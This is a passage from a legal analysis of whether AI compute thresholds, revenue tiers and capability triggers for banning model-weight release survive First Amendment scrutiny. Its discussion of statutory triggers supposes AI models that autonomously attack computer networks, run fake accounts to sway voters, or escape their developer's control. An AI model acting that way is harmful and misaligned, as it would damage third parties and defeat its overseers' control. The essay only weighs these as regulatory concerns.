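The original RAISE Act also had a cost test for distilled models, which are smaller models that a developer trains on a larger model's outputs. Model B needs only about 3.3 million chip-hours, or $6.7 million at $2 an hour. That is nowhere near $100 million, but it is above the $5 million figure for distilled models. The Act could therefore have covered Model B if its developer had distilled it from a frontier model. An official would also have had to find that the small model had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the large one, so this part of the Act was not purely a cost rule. (Cooley's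 *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes $5 million as the minimum for a single frontier model, but in the bill it applies only to distilled ones.)

The amended Act replaced compute cost with revenue, which describes the company and may have nothing to do with the model. A start-up that has raised $5 billion from investors but sold nothing stays out of the upper tier because it has no revenue, while a supermarket chain that trains one large model falls within it.

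### Applying *Reed* and *City of Austin* to a FLOP count

The modern test for content-based rules comes from *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015). Gilbert, Arizona, allowed "ideological" signs of up to 20 square feet, but limited signs giving directions to an event to 6 square feet and allowed them to go up no more than 12 hours before the event. The town twice cited a small church that had no building of its own and used signs to tell people where it would meet on Sunday.

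The Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message, even if the government's motive is harmless. The Court added that a law with neutral wording is still content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the speech, or adopted it because it disagreed with the message.

Some lower courts took *Reed* to mean that a rule is content-based whenever an official has to read a sign to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court rejected that as too extreme. Austin allowed digital signs advertising things on the same premises, but would not let billboard companies digitise signs advertising things off the premises. An inspector had to read a sign only to learn where the advertised thing was. The Court held that the distinction was content-neutral because it did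 not depend on the sign's substantive message.

A compute threshold passes this part of the test easily. An auditor can apply it using either the number of active parameters and training tokens or the number of chips and how long they ran. The auditor doesn't need to prompt the model, whereas Austin's inspectors had to read the words on the billboard. Model A's count would still be 1.92 × 10^26 if all 80 trillion of its training tokens had been poetry.

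Counting the computation used to train a model can be difficult. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that it is unclear whether to count the computation another model used to generate training data, or the work repeated when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. They worry that states will answer these questions differently and that companies will arrange their training to stay just under the threshold. These are serious problems for whoever audits the developer, but none of them depends on the content of the model's output.

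SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions each year. The department must aim for definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. The legislature presumably wanted this for practical reasons, but it also helps defend the law in court, because an outsider who can check the compute figure from hardware records doesn't need to judge the model's answers.

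The executive order's lower threshold for biological sequence data is harder to defend as content-neutral than the general threshold, because it depended on the subject of the training data. Model B, at 4.8 × 10^24 operations, would have reached 48 times the lower threshold if its developer had trained it mostly on protein sequences. If the developer had used biology textbooks, the general threshold would have applied, and the model would have fallen well below it. The government could argue that "sequence data" describes a file format more than a topic, but that seems hard to maintain because nobody could explain why the threshold is a thousand times lower without talking about biology. A release ban that used this threshold would be at serious risk of strict scrutiny, unless the court held that weights trained on sequences are not speech.

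The state laws also cover only "foundation models", which developers train on broad data and design for general use. This limit looks content-neutral because breadth is not a topic, but a developer could compare the exemption for specialised models to the one for specialist journals in *Arkansas Writers' Project v. Ragland* (1987). In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a sales tax that applied to general-interest magazines but exempted religious, professional, trade and sports journals. The comparison is imperfect because the AI statutes don't list favoured subjects, as Arkansas did. It would be much closer if a legislature exempted medical or educational models by name.

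### Paradis on the size of a model

Paradis argues that laws on model size deserve strict scrutiny, comparing them to laws on the resolution or colour range of an image, or on the modality and tone of a piece of music. In his view, all of these burden how people put speech together and spread it. He does not think this rules out regulation, and notes that laws concerning national security have sometimes survived.

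*Ward v. Rock Against Racism* (1989) counts against his musical comparison. New York City required bands at an open-air stage in Central Park to use the city's sound equipment and technician, who helped control the volume and the mix. A concert's organisers objected that this interfered with their artistic control. The Supreme Court treated the rule as content-neutral and upheld it under intermediate scrutiny. Since a rule about how music sounds can evidently be content-neutral, a rule about how much computation went into a model can be too.

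A better argument, close to the one Paradis makes, is that a cap on compute might rule out kinds of writing that only large models do well. Similarly, a law limiting books to 300 pages would favour no topic, but some ideas need more space, and authors would be right to complain.

Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* sets out both sides of a similar dispute about limits on training or using very large models. Supporters could say that such limits target computation and affect artists only incidentally. Opponents could answer that people use generative AI largely to produce prose, images and music, so the effect on expression is much more than incidental. Opponents may well be right that the limits burden a lot of speech, but that does not show that the limits favor some messages over others.

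A court can strike down a law that heavily burdens speech without finding it content-based. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), a town had banned nearly all signs at people's homes, and a resident wanted to put a small anti-war sign in her window. The Supreme Court assumed the ban was content-neutral and still struck it down, because it almost completely closed off an important way of speaking. A ban on publishing any model above a fixed size might fail for the same reason, though the developer would still have to make that argument under intermediate scrutiny.

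### When only a few speakers qualify

A compute threshold doesn't name any companies, but people in the industry know which ones it covers. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American firms building frontier systems at five to ten.

That number raises a concern under *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). Minnesota taxed the paper and ink that publishers used, but exempted the first $100,000 each year. In 1974 only 11 publishers, which produced 14 of the state's 388 paid-circulation newspapers, owed any tax. The Minneapolis Star and Tribune Company paid $608,634 of the $893,355 collected, or about two-thirds.

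The Supreme Court struck down the tax even though it found no sign, apart from the tax's structure, that the legislature wanted to punish anybody. A state that can single out the press can threaten it, and the threat is worse if the state can pick a few large papers. Minnesota defended the exemption as fair to small publishers, but offered nothing comparable to small businesses outside the press.

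The government's best answer comes from *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994). Congress had required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations, using up to a third of their channels. The cable companies said Congress was favouring broadcasters. The Court held that a distinction between speakers calls for strict scrutiny when it reflects a preference for what the favoured speakers say. The Court found that Congress had a reason to treat cable companies differently that didn't depend on anyone's programmes, because a cable company controls the wire into the house and can cut a station off.

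*Turner* supports a compute threshold if the government can show that very large models have some special characteristic that matters regardless of what they express. The government would need evidence of this, and how well compute tracks danger is disputed. Developers can also cite *Turner*. The Court distinguished the Minnesota tax partly because the cable rules applied to almost every cable system in the country, and no current compute threshold applies to almost every model. The government can respond that a threshold covers any company that trains a big enough model, and that more companies will do so as computing gets cheaper.

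*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) eases the concern that a statute is vulnerable because it covers few companies. The law in that case named TikTok and its Chinese parent, ByteDance, and barred the app from the United States unless ByteDance sold it. The Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. It relied on TikTok's scale, the data the app collected from 170 million American users and the risk of Chinese control. A compute or cost threshold that names no company should therefore be able to qualify for intermediate scrutiny too.

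But the opinion offers less support than that suggests. The justices stressed that it was narrow and wrote that a law targeting any other speaker would need its own inquiry. Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result but had serious reservations about whether the law was content-neutral. The law's main justification was preventing foreign access to personal data, which does not apply to a rule against an American company publishing its own weights.

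Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic is more extreme than a threshold because it imposed a licence requirement on two named models of one company. The order concerned hosted access, but an official could presumably try a similar one against a planned release. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce relied on a regulation about military-intelligence uses without explaining which uses the models enabled. Congress gave the justices in the TikTok case a much fuller explanation.

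### Why revenue is more exposed than compute

Two companies could train identical copies of Model A after one earned $600 million in the previous year and the other earned $400 million. A release ban with SB 53's revenue tier would stop only the first company from publishing the weights. The government couldn't explain this difference by the danger of the weights, which would be the same. A compute threshold would at least treat the two companies alike.

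Revenue makes sense as a trigger for paperwork requirements because large companies can afford lawyers and auditors. The AGORA copy of SB 53 includes a legislative finding about not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. States exempt small businesses from many other rules, which answers the objection that defeated Minnesota's exemption. These reasons don't justify a revenue tier in a release ban, because weights are equally easy to download whatever the developer's revenue, and a small developer needs no extra staff to obey a ban.

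The payment clause in the amended RAISE Act is probably the closest provision in these laws to the Minnesota tax. The regulator divides its running costs among the large frontier developers, and a company that has not paid its share may not deploy its models. A few large publishers of models would pay for something that smaller publishers get free. New York could rely on *Cox v. New Hampshire* (1941), in which the Supreme Court allowed a fee that covered the cost of administering parade permits. That defence seems good as long as the charges cover only the cost of supervising these companies. It would weaken if the regulator began charging them for its general work on AI.

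Ball and Ramakrishnan would go further and base the trigger on the company itself. Under their sample text, a covered developer is one that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They compare this to regulating banks, whose products change quickly and whose risks depend on how the whole institution behaves.

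There are good reasons to regulate AI companies rather than particular models. A company can create serious risks by failing to vet its employees or by letting a foreign government steal a secret training method, and no rule about a particular model deals with either. An entity-based law also avoids having to define a "new" model, which is difficult when developers constantly modify and combine old ones. Regulators would find it easier to track a few companies than many models.

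These reasons mostly support supervising what a company does internally, where the First Amendment may hardly matter. Newspapers, for example, must obey labour and safety law like any other employer. The same trigger works much less well for publication. A company that spends $2 billion a year would need permission to publish a tiny harmless model, while a laboratory that spends $50 million could publish Model B without it. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge a similar gap. They think an entity-based law might not be enough if models behind the frontier became able to help many people make biological weapons, and they have no very good answer for those models.

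A hybrid law could apply to any company that has trained at least one model above 10^26 operations. This would tie coverage to something the company has done, and it would be easier to defend than a threshold based on revenue. But if the law restricted all the company's releases, including the small models, the company could still argue that the state was regulating the speaker.

### Whether compute is a proxy for content

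The developer has had trouble showing that a compute threshold depends on content. Its better argument concerns the justification for the threshold. Under *Reed*, a facially neutral rule is content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to the content of the regulated speech. Legislators chose compute because they believe that large models are more likely to do dangerous things, including telling people how to make weapons.

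A developer could quote SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk partly as a model's "expert-level assistance" with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but excludes information that people can already find in similar form elsewhere. This definition determines what developers must assess, not which models the law covers. Even so, it suggests that the drafters were thinking about what a model would tell a reader.

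The leading case is *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014). Massachusetts had made it a crime to stand within 35 feet of an abortion clinic's entrance, with exceptions for patients, staff and people passing through. Opponents of abortion who wanted to speak to women on their way in argued that the law targeted speech about abortion because it applied only at these clinics. Chief Justice Roberts disagreed, reasoning that a neutral law does not become content-based just because it affects speech on one topic more than others. The state was concerned about blocked doorways and crowded sidewalks, which are problems regardless of what people are saying.

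He also explained what would have changed his mind. The law would not have been neutral if the state's concern had been the direct impact of speech on its audience, such as offence or discomfort. (The state lost anyway, because the zones burdened more speech than necessary.)

Preventing dangerous instructions does not seem to be a content-neutral justification for a threshold, because the harm occurs when a novice understands what the model writes and acts on it. If a state worried about bomb manuals banned all books over 400 pages because it believed long books were more likely to contain complete instructions, page count would be neutral but the state's reason for using it would not. A court would probably treat the ban as content-based.

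The government could reply that *McCullen* concerned offended listeners, whereas here the victims are other people. This distinction does not help much, because the harm to those victims still depends on what readers learn from the text.

A better reply is that some of the harms don't depend on informing anyone, such as when a model breaks into a hospital's network or escapes its developer's control. SB 53 lists both kinds of harm alongside help with weapons. *TikTok* is useful to the government here. Congress passed that law because of China's access to data and its ability to manipulate what users saw, and the challengers called the second reason content-based. The Court relied only on the first, because the record showed that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. A legislature could try to defend a compute threshold in the same way if it had gathered solid evidence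 about autonomous hacking, but not if all its hearings were about pathogens.

The government could also distinguish the weights from the later output. Publishing Model B does not itself tell anyone how to grow a virus. Someone has to download the model and ask, and the developer did not write the answer. On this view, the government is concerned with how other people use the file, regardless of what it expresses. Whether this distinction works depends on why the court treated weights as speech. If the court accepted Paradis's argument that weights encode a view of the world from the training data, then what the model can output is the content of the speech, and the distinction fails. If it protected weights because researchers study them, the distinction is much stronger, since the government does not object to anything the researchers learn.

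Finally, the government could argue that nobody knows what the largest new models can do until someone has tested them. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of AI regulation, for now, is to reduce this uncertainty. The government could defend a rule that delays the release of any model above 10^26 operations until testing is complete without assuming that the model will produce any particular content. This argument would support a short delay but not a permanent ban, because once the tests are done, the government knows what the model can do and has to use the results to justify still forbidding release.

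A compute threshold that triggers a duty to test or report would probably count as content-neutral. Whether one that triggers a ban on release would also count would depend largely on the legislative record. Fitting the threshold more closely to the danger may weaken lawmakers' claim to neutrality. If they lower the number for models with biology capabilities, or set it at the size at which models begin to give useful advice on pathogens, a developer can more easily show that lawmakers were targeting the advice from the start.

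## Capability triggers and the difference between what a model does and what it says

A developer who challenges a compute threshold has to show that lawmakers were concerned about what models say. A developer who challenges a capability trigger doesn't have to show this, because the statute names the ability that lawmakers fear. Suppose a law forbids publishing a model's weights if evaluators find that the model can substantially help a person with no scientific training make a pathogen. This law would cover Model B, the smaller of the two hypothetical models, but not Model A.

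If a court has accepted that weights are at least partly speech, Model B's developer will call the law content-based and ask for strict scrutiny. The government will answer that it restricts the file because of what the file does, much as it might restrict a burglar's tool, and ask for intermediate scrutiny. Neither side seems right about every capability.

### The developer's argument

The developer can point to three features of the law. It singles out a subject, the making of pathogens. Evaluators have to read what the model writes on that subject to apply the law. And the law's purpose is to prevent a harm that begins when somebody reads the model's answer and learns from it. Under *Reed*, either the subject or the purpose could be enough to make the law content-based, which would normally trigger strict scrutiny.

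The trigger depends on whether the model's help works, not on the topic alone. Model A could write a long and accurate history of smallpox without coming under the law. Similarly, a ban on selling radar jammers mentions radar, but nobody thinks of it as a restriction on speech about radar. The trigger may still fail under the First Amendment, though, because whether advice works often depends on what the adviser says.

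The objection that evaluators must read a model's answers is weaker after *City of Austin*, where inspectors could read a sign to learn where the advertised thing was. But an evaluator who grades a model's answer about a faulty laboratory procedure must also judge its substance, because she has to decide whether the model found the real fault. The government can fairly respond that she reads the answers only as evidence, just as a medical board marks exam papers without censoring the candidates. This response works only if the answers are evidence of something more than an ability to give the same answers to the public. Evaluators can test some capabilities with hardly any reading. For example, they can find out whether a model broke into a practice network by checking whether it copied a file they had hidden there.

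The developer's argument therefore depends mostly on the kind of harm. *McCullen* supports the developer if the harm depends on a reader understanding what the model writes, as it does with Model B's instructions, but not if a model breaks into a network by itself. One statute could be content-based for the first capability and content-neutral for the second.

### *Corley* and the skeleton key

The government's main precedent is about copying films. In the 1990s, film studios sold DVDs encrypted with a system called CSS, so that only licensed players could show the films, and those players would not copy them. In September 1999, Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online reverse engineered a licensed player and extracted its keys. Johansen then wrote DeCSS, a program anyone could use to make an unlocked copy of a film on DVD. He was apparently trying to build a player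 for the Linux operating system, which had no licensed one.

Eric Corley published the hacker magazine *2600*. In November 1999 he posted an article on its website about DeCSS, a program that decrypts DVDs, and included the program's code at the end. He later testified that journalists have to show their evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture. Eight studios sued him under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids trafficking in technology designed mainly to defeat digital locks on copyrighted works. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered Corley to stop posting the code and knowingly linking to other sites that had it.

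The Second Circuit affirmed the order in *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Corley* (2001). The judges agreed that code is speech when it conveys information to a human being, as it does when one programmer reads another's work. But they held that a program's capacity to make a computer do something is not speech. The law applied to DeCSS only because of that capacity. They compared the law to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, which would be content-neutral even if some keys had a slogan on them.

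Corley argued that the law targeted scientific expression on one topic, techniques for getting around CSS. The Second Circuit rejected this argument, which helps a government defending a trigger that names pathogens. The order then survived intermediate scrutiny, partly because Corley suggested no alternative that would prevent instant worldwide distribution of the working program while restricting its message less.

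A second appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, later reasoned the same way in *Green* (2022). It read the copyright act as aimed at what code does and applied intermediate scrutiny, as Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) recount in *Intentionally Unintentional*.

In Lawfare, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein extend the argument to weights. They say SB 1047 restricted the transmission of weights because of the dangerous capabilities that weights enable. Courts have repeatedly upheld restrictions of this kind on source code, which people can read, unlike weights. The three argue that if such a rule is neutral for source code, it should be easier to defend for weights.

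### When the function is to write

When a user ran DeCSS, all it did was bypass the encryption on DVDs, which is what Congress wanted to prevent. The text that Model B writes hurts nobody until somebody acts on it.

The court in *Corley* considered this kind of difference because Corley's lawyers had compared code to blueprints and recipes. It refused to treat DeCSS as pure speech because a blueprint or recipe has no effect without "human comprehension of its content, human decision-making, and human action," while code can take effect at the click of a mouse. Model B's instructions for growing a virus, however, are almost literally a recipe. The government would therefore be citing *Corley* to restrict a program whose dangerous output is something the court contrasted with code.

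The government can argue that it is restricting the machine that writes the recipes, not the recipes themselves. This argument has some merit, because Model B produces a recipe for anyone who asks and can also suggest why a novice's attempt failed, which a printed page cannot do. These abilities probably make Model B more dangerous than a book, but they don't obviously make its help something other than speech, since a human tutor gives the same help and the First Amendment protects tutors.

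*Vartuli*, an earlier decision that the court discussed in *Corley*, offers a narrower ground for denying First Amendment protection. The defendants sold software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures, and told customers to follow its signals with "no second-guessing." The Second Circuit held that the signals, though they were words, were not protected speech as the defendants marketed them, because customers were supposed to obey them mechanically. The court acknowledged that the signals might well be speech for a customer who treated them as advice to consider.

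Model B is a weak match for the case of the obedient trader. A novice could follow its steps without understanding them, but a developer is unlikely to market it for that use, and laboratory work usually takes some judgment. The comparison would be much stronger for a model that sends its instructions directly to a machine. The court in *Corley* read *Vartuli* to mean that what a programmer communicates to a computer never gets protection.

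*Corley* also depends on how directly releasing the program led to the harm. A commentator had objected that "functionality" was a stand-in for the effects of using the code. Judge Kaplan, in a passage that the appeals court quoted at length, agreed but defended the approach. Once a program that defeats access controls is on the internet, he wrote, the only rational assumption is that people will use it for that purpose. Each recipient can then pass on a perfect copy.

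Model B can also be copied perfectly, but the comparison is weaker in other respects. Most people who download it will never ask about dangerous pathogens, and anyone who does will still need materials and equipment. Although the worst outcome is far graver than lost film sales, Kaplan relied largely on how quickly and surely misuse would follow release, and the government would have less evidence of either for Model B.

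The two kinds of software also differ in how many other uses they have. The copyright act covers tools that are designed mainly to break digital locks, have little other commercial use, or are marketed for breaking locks. Model B might help a vaccine laboratory every day, and a general-purpose model has many lawful uses. The Second Circuit did not rest its finding of neutrality on the act's limits, but they must have made it easier to believe that Congress cared only about locks.

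The government could avoid most of these difficulties by showing that a model's text is not speech. In Lawfare, Salib and his co-authors say that nobody is communicating when a general model answers a question. For example, ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, a subject OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing about. Atkinson and colleagues add that models do not intend to communicate, and conclude that users have at most a weak right to receive the output. On this view, Model B's instructions are more like a defective product than a recipe in a book.

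That argument is plausible about the developer, who didn't write the instructions and may never have imagined them, but it is harder to accept about the user, who reads the answer as she would anything else. Even the Lawfare article allows for users' rights as listeners. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the legal status of model output is unsettled, and that if output were speech, a rule stopping models from explaining how to build a bomb might be a prior restraint. A legislature that relies on this defence takes a risk, because no court appears to have decided the point.

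### Two cases in which the government called speech conduct

Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give "material support" to a foreign terrorist organisation. Such support includes money and explosives, but also "training" and "expert advice or assistance." The plaintiffs in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2010, wanted to teach members of the PKK, a Kurdish militant group, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. They also wanted to advocate politically for Kurds in Turkey and Tamils in Sri Lanka.

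The government argued that the law regulated conduct, namely dealing with terrorist groups, and only incidentally burdened speech, so intermediate scrutiny should apply. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. The statute defines training as instruction that imparts "a specific skill, as opposed to general knowledge," so whether the plaintiffs could speak to the PKK depended on what they said. The law might usually restrict conduct, but the conduct that brought these plaintiffs under it was communicating a message.

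*Holder* weakens the government's case for the pathogen trigger. One defence of the trigger is that it depends on whether the model's help works, since a model can discuss smallpox at length and remain legal. But the distinction in *Holder* between a specific skill and general knowledge also separated useful from less useful speech on the same subject, and the Court treated that distinction as content-based.

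The government won anyway, 6 to 3, in an opinion by Chief Justice Roberts, according to SCOTUSblog's *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*. Roberts accepted a finding by Congress that foreign terrorist groups are so tainted by their crimes that any contribution to them helps the violence. Even peaceful training could free up resources for attacks and make a group look legitimate. Salib and his co-authors cite the government's power to restrict speech that helps foreign terrorists as another reason rules like SB 1047 should survive.

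*Holder* gives less support to a rule on weights than the government's victory suggests. The Court stressed that the law covered only speech to, or in coordination with, groups the speaker knows to be terrorist organisations. Anyone could still write independently about those groups. A developer who posts Model B publicly, without working with any terrorist group, is in this respect closer to an independent writer. Still, the case establishes that a content-based rule about useful knowledge can survive when the danger is serious enough and the rule is narrow.

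The second, more recent case concerns a 2019 Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from practising "conversion therapy" with minors. The law defined this as any practice or treatment that attempts to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Two lower courts held that the law regulated professional conduct and burdened speech only incidentally, and they applied rational-basis review.

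In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed 8–1. Justice Gorsuch wrote that Chiles's words do not become conduct just because the state calls them a treatment, and that the First Amendment "is no word game." Colorado pointed out that most applications of its law might concern physical methods such as electric shocks. Gorsuch answered that a court must ask whether the law regulates speech in the case at hand. He reasoned that if a state could reclassify talk therapy as conduct, it could do the same to teaching or protesting.

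He then described two situations in which a law really does restrict speech only as an incident of regulating conduct:

- The law restricts the speech only because it is integrally related to unlawful conduct. His example was speech promoting the sale of contraband.
- The law restricts expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to its content. His example was a ban on outdoor fires that also stops someone from burning a flag.

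Colorado's law fit neither description. Anyone could legally take the steps Chiles discussed with her clients, but the state objected to what she told them.

The government could have a somewhat stronger case with Model B, because making a biological weapon is a crime and the instructions at least concern unlawful conduct. But the publisher is not taking part in a sale or any other criminal transaction, and may have no particular criminal in mind. It is doubtful that courts would extend the doctrine on criminal instructions to a file with millions of lawful uses. The comparison with the fire ban is also worse for the government here, because the government objects to Model B for the information its instructions give a reader.

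NetChoice's *SCOTUS to Colorado* reads the decision as a warning to legislators who regulate AI systems' recommendations or outputs as "business conduct." That reading is too broad, as might be expected from a group that litigates against such laws. The case concerned a person speaking aloud to a client, which Gorsuch called perhaps the quintessential form of protected speech. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) stresses how narrow the holding was. The Court sent the case back to the Tenth Circuit without striking down the law. Nothing in the opinion overrules *Corley*, and a court could consistently hold that talk therapy is speech and that a working burglary program is partly not speech.

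Still, *Chiles* makes the common habit of drafting one broad definition risky. A legislature might define a single "hazardous capability" that covers autonomous hacking, help with pathogens and much else, and then defend the whole definition as a rule about what models do. If Model B's only hazardous capability is explaining things, its developer can challenge the law as applied to Model B. Pointing out that the same definition also covers models that break into computers would do little to help the government.

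### Kagan's opening for viewpoint-neutral rules

Colorado's law let a counsellor help a client accept a gay identity but not help a client try to change it. Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, agreed in *Chiles* that this was viewpoint discrimination, but wrote separately to say that a content-based but viewpoint-neutral rule would be a harder case.

Courts distrust content-based rules, she reasoned, because they worry that officials are suppressing ideas they dislike. Where there is no realistic possibility of that, she wrote, the Court has often reviewed such rules less strictly. She cited *Vidal v. Elster* (2024), in which the Court declined to apply strict scrutiny to a trademark restriction that was content-based but viewpoint-neutral. She thought the same might be true of some rules on what doctors and counsellors say to patients.

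The pathogen trigger looks like a good candidate for Kagan's approach. No side of a public debate believes that novices should be able to grow dangerous viruses, or at least none that the trigger favours or punishes. It treats a model the same whether its developer is a libertarian or a socialist. If a judge followed Kagan's approach, the government could admit that the trigger is content-based and still argue for less than strict scrutiny.

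Relying on the concurrence would be risky, because only two justices signed it. Justice Jackson, who dissented, also wanted weaker review for Colorado's law, but largely because it regulated licensed medical care, which a software company does not provide by posting a file. The majority, which included Kagan and Sotomayor, repeated that strict scrutiny is the general rule for content-based laws. *Vidal* shows that the rule has exceptions, but it concerned trademarks, which are very different from model weights.

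### Network attacks, pathogens and voters

Suppose a legislature considers three separate triggers. Each would forbid publishing the weights of a model that can do one of these things:

- carry out an attack on a computer network without human help;
- give a novice workable instructions for a pathogen;
- persuade voters to change their vote.

One way to compare what a model does with what it says is to ask whether the harm would still occur if the model wrote in a language no human could read.

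In the network attack, the model finds a weakness, sends commands and copies the files, and the target computer executes the commands whether or not anyone can read them. A language model does this by producing text, which other software passes to a computer, but under *Vartuli*, as the Second Circuit reads it, communication addressed to a computer gets no protection. Somebody also has to start the model and choose a target, but the court in *Corley* held that such a brief human intervention did not turn DeCSS into pure speech.

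A trigger for autonomous attacks is therefore close to the ban on skeleton keys. The government would have the same concern even if the model had never conveyed information to anyone. *Chiles* does not bar such a trigger, because a break-in is conduct and the government is not relabeling speech. The developer can still argue that publishing the weights also conveys information to researchers, but that brings the case within *Corley*, where the law burdened the speech part of a program only incidentally. Intermediate scrutiny therefore seems likely.

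The pathogen instructions are dangerous only if the novice understands them well enough to carry them out. This puts the trigger on the recipe side of the distinction between code and recipes in *Corley*, which weakens the government's case. The trigger also closely resembles the "specific skill" that made the law in *Holder* content-based. The government can still reasonably argue that nobody speaks when Model B writes, that the instructions concern a grave crime, and that the trigger takes no side in any debate. If a court rejects the first argument, the trigger is probably content-based, and the government should prepare to defend it under strict scrutiny.

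One biological capability is closer to the network attack. A model might design a genetic sequence and send it straight to automated equipment that makes it. The sequence works chemically, without having to persuade or teach anyone. Salib and his co-authors cite protein design as an entirely non-expressive use of AI. A trigger for this capability would be easier to call neutral than one for teaching laboratory technique, even though both concern pathogens.

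Persuasion is the hardest capability to defend regulating as function rather than speech. Legislators fear that a voter will read an argument, find it convincing and vote differently, which is also what political speech aims to achieve. The effect depends entirely on the voter reading the message.

Evaluators could measure persuasion without reading the model's output. They could ask a thousand volunteers how they plan to vote, before and after talking to the model, and count how many change their answer. A court would probably still consider a trigger based on this count to be content-based, even though it looks as neutral as a compute threshold, because the count measures the effect of speech on its audience.

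The answers available for Model B are not available here either. Changing one's vote is lawful, as were the steps Chiles's clients wanted to take, so the speech has no connection to a crime. A government that restricts software for being good at changing votes also gives people reason to suspect that it fears losing an election. Kagan would relax scrutiny only where there is no realistic possibility that officials are suppressing ideas. If evaluators tested only whether a model could move voters toward one party, the trigger would become viewpoint-based in practice.

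### Moving a trigger by drafting

Legislators can choose which version of a capability they write into the law. A trigger is easier to defend as neutral if evaluators must observe the model completing an act rather than giving a good answer. The table compares possible wordings for the same broad danger.

| Danger | Trigger that measures answers | Trigger that measures acts |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack | the model explains how to exploit a weakness that testers describe | the model enters an unfamiliar test network, with nobody choosing its steps |
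| Pathogen | the model matches specialists on written questions about laboratory technique | the model designs a harmless stand-in sequence and runs the equipment that makes it |
| Influence on voters | the model changes volunteers' voting plans in conversation | the model opens and runs thousands of fake accounts without direction |

The wording of a trigger matters most for network attacks. A model that explains a weakness to a student is teaching, and a trigger that counted the explanation would have most of the problems of the pathogen trigger. If the test instead requires the model to break in by itself, the harm no longer depends on what the student does with an explanation. Legislators who want to rely on *Corley* should exclude explanations from the trigger, even if a good explanation is some evidence that the model could also carry out the attack.

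Changing the test can also make a trigger look more like a rule about acts than it is. Evaluators might give novices access to Model B and record how many complete a harmless laboratory task. This would measure completed acts, but the novices would perform them after learning from what the model wrote. Such a study gives better evidence of danger than a written exam, but it does not make the trigger any more neutral, because the harm still depends on a person reading the model's output and acting on it. A statute that called the result "operational uplift" would relabel speech in the way the Court rejected in *Chiles*.

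The wording for influence on voters moves the trigger only part of the way from what a model says to what it does. Opening fake accounts is conduct, and a legislature may object to it no matter what the accounts post. But few legislators would care about accounts that posted nothing, and a court may notice that. A narrower option is to cover only fraud, one of the traditional categories in which content-based rules do not automatically face strict scrutiny. But that category is narrow, and as the justices recalled in *Chiles*, the Court has already refused to expand old laws on fraud and defamation into a general power to punish false statements.

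In *Holder*, the plaintiffs' vagueness challenge failed partly because Congress had defined the law's terms and required speakers to know what kind of group they were helping. A capability trigger could likewise define substantial help and require that the developer know the test results. But the definition in *Holder* that separated a specific skill from general knowledge also showed the Court that the law depended on content. A legislature that precisely defines the help it forbids will probably be describing what the model says, which could expose the trigger to the same finding.

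Putting each capability in its own clause takes little effort and is probably wise. A court could then reject the clause on voters and leave the clause on network attacks in force, and the government would not have to use evidence about hacking to justify a rule about instructions.

A trigger that measures only acts would leave a serious gap for pathogens. Model B writes instructions but does not run laboratory equipment, so it would fall outside such a trigger and its developer could publish it freely. To cover a model that is dangerous because of what it can teach a novice, legislators will probably have to write a content-based rule and gather the evidence to defend it as one.

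## What compute thresholds catch and miss

A legislature might choose a compute threshold simply because it is easier to defend as content-neutral than a trigger that describes what a model can teach. But a compute threshold is less accurate. It can miss a dangerous model that took little compute, or raise a false alarm by stopping a harmless model that took a lot. If biology is the only danger that counts, a threshold of 10^26 operations misses Model B, the small biology specialist, and raises a false alarm on Model A. How often real models behave like these two is an empirical question, and the answer has been changing quickly.

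### Why regulators reach for compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, made the fullest early case for compute thresholds. They start from scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction errors fall as its training compute rises. Models with fewer errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm if misused. Each of these relationships is imprecise, so they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

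They prefer it anyway, mostly for practical reasons. Developers can work out the figure before training, and a cloud provider can confirm it from its own usage records without seeing the developer's code or data. Nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. Because compute costs money, a threshold also exempts small developers without a separate definition of "small". Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 prices, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and 10^25 cost about $7 million.

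They also think the threshold is hard to evade. With a given set of algorithms, a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold gets a weaker model, which is roughly what the regulator wanted.

But they defend compute only as an "initial filter", which falls well short of justifying a release ban. In their view, a crude measure should trigger light, provisional duties, such as notifying the government and running tests, and the results should determine whether anything more burdensome follows. They would allow precautions based on compute alone if the developer can drop them once they prove unnecessary. This advice is fairly consistent with a short delay for testing but not with a permanent ban.

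Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, reached a similar position a year later. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI but wrote in their own names. They still preferred compute thresholds to developer-based ones, but expected any fixed compute threshold to become obsolete by default and wanted lawmakers to pair it with capability tests.

### Hooker's case against

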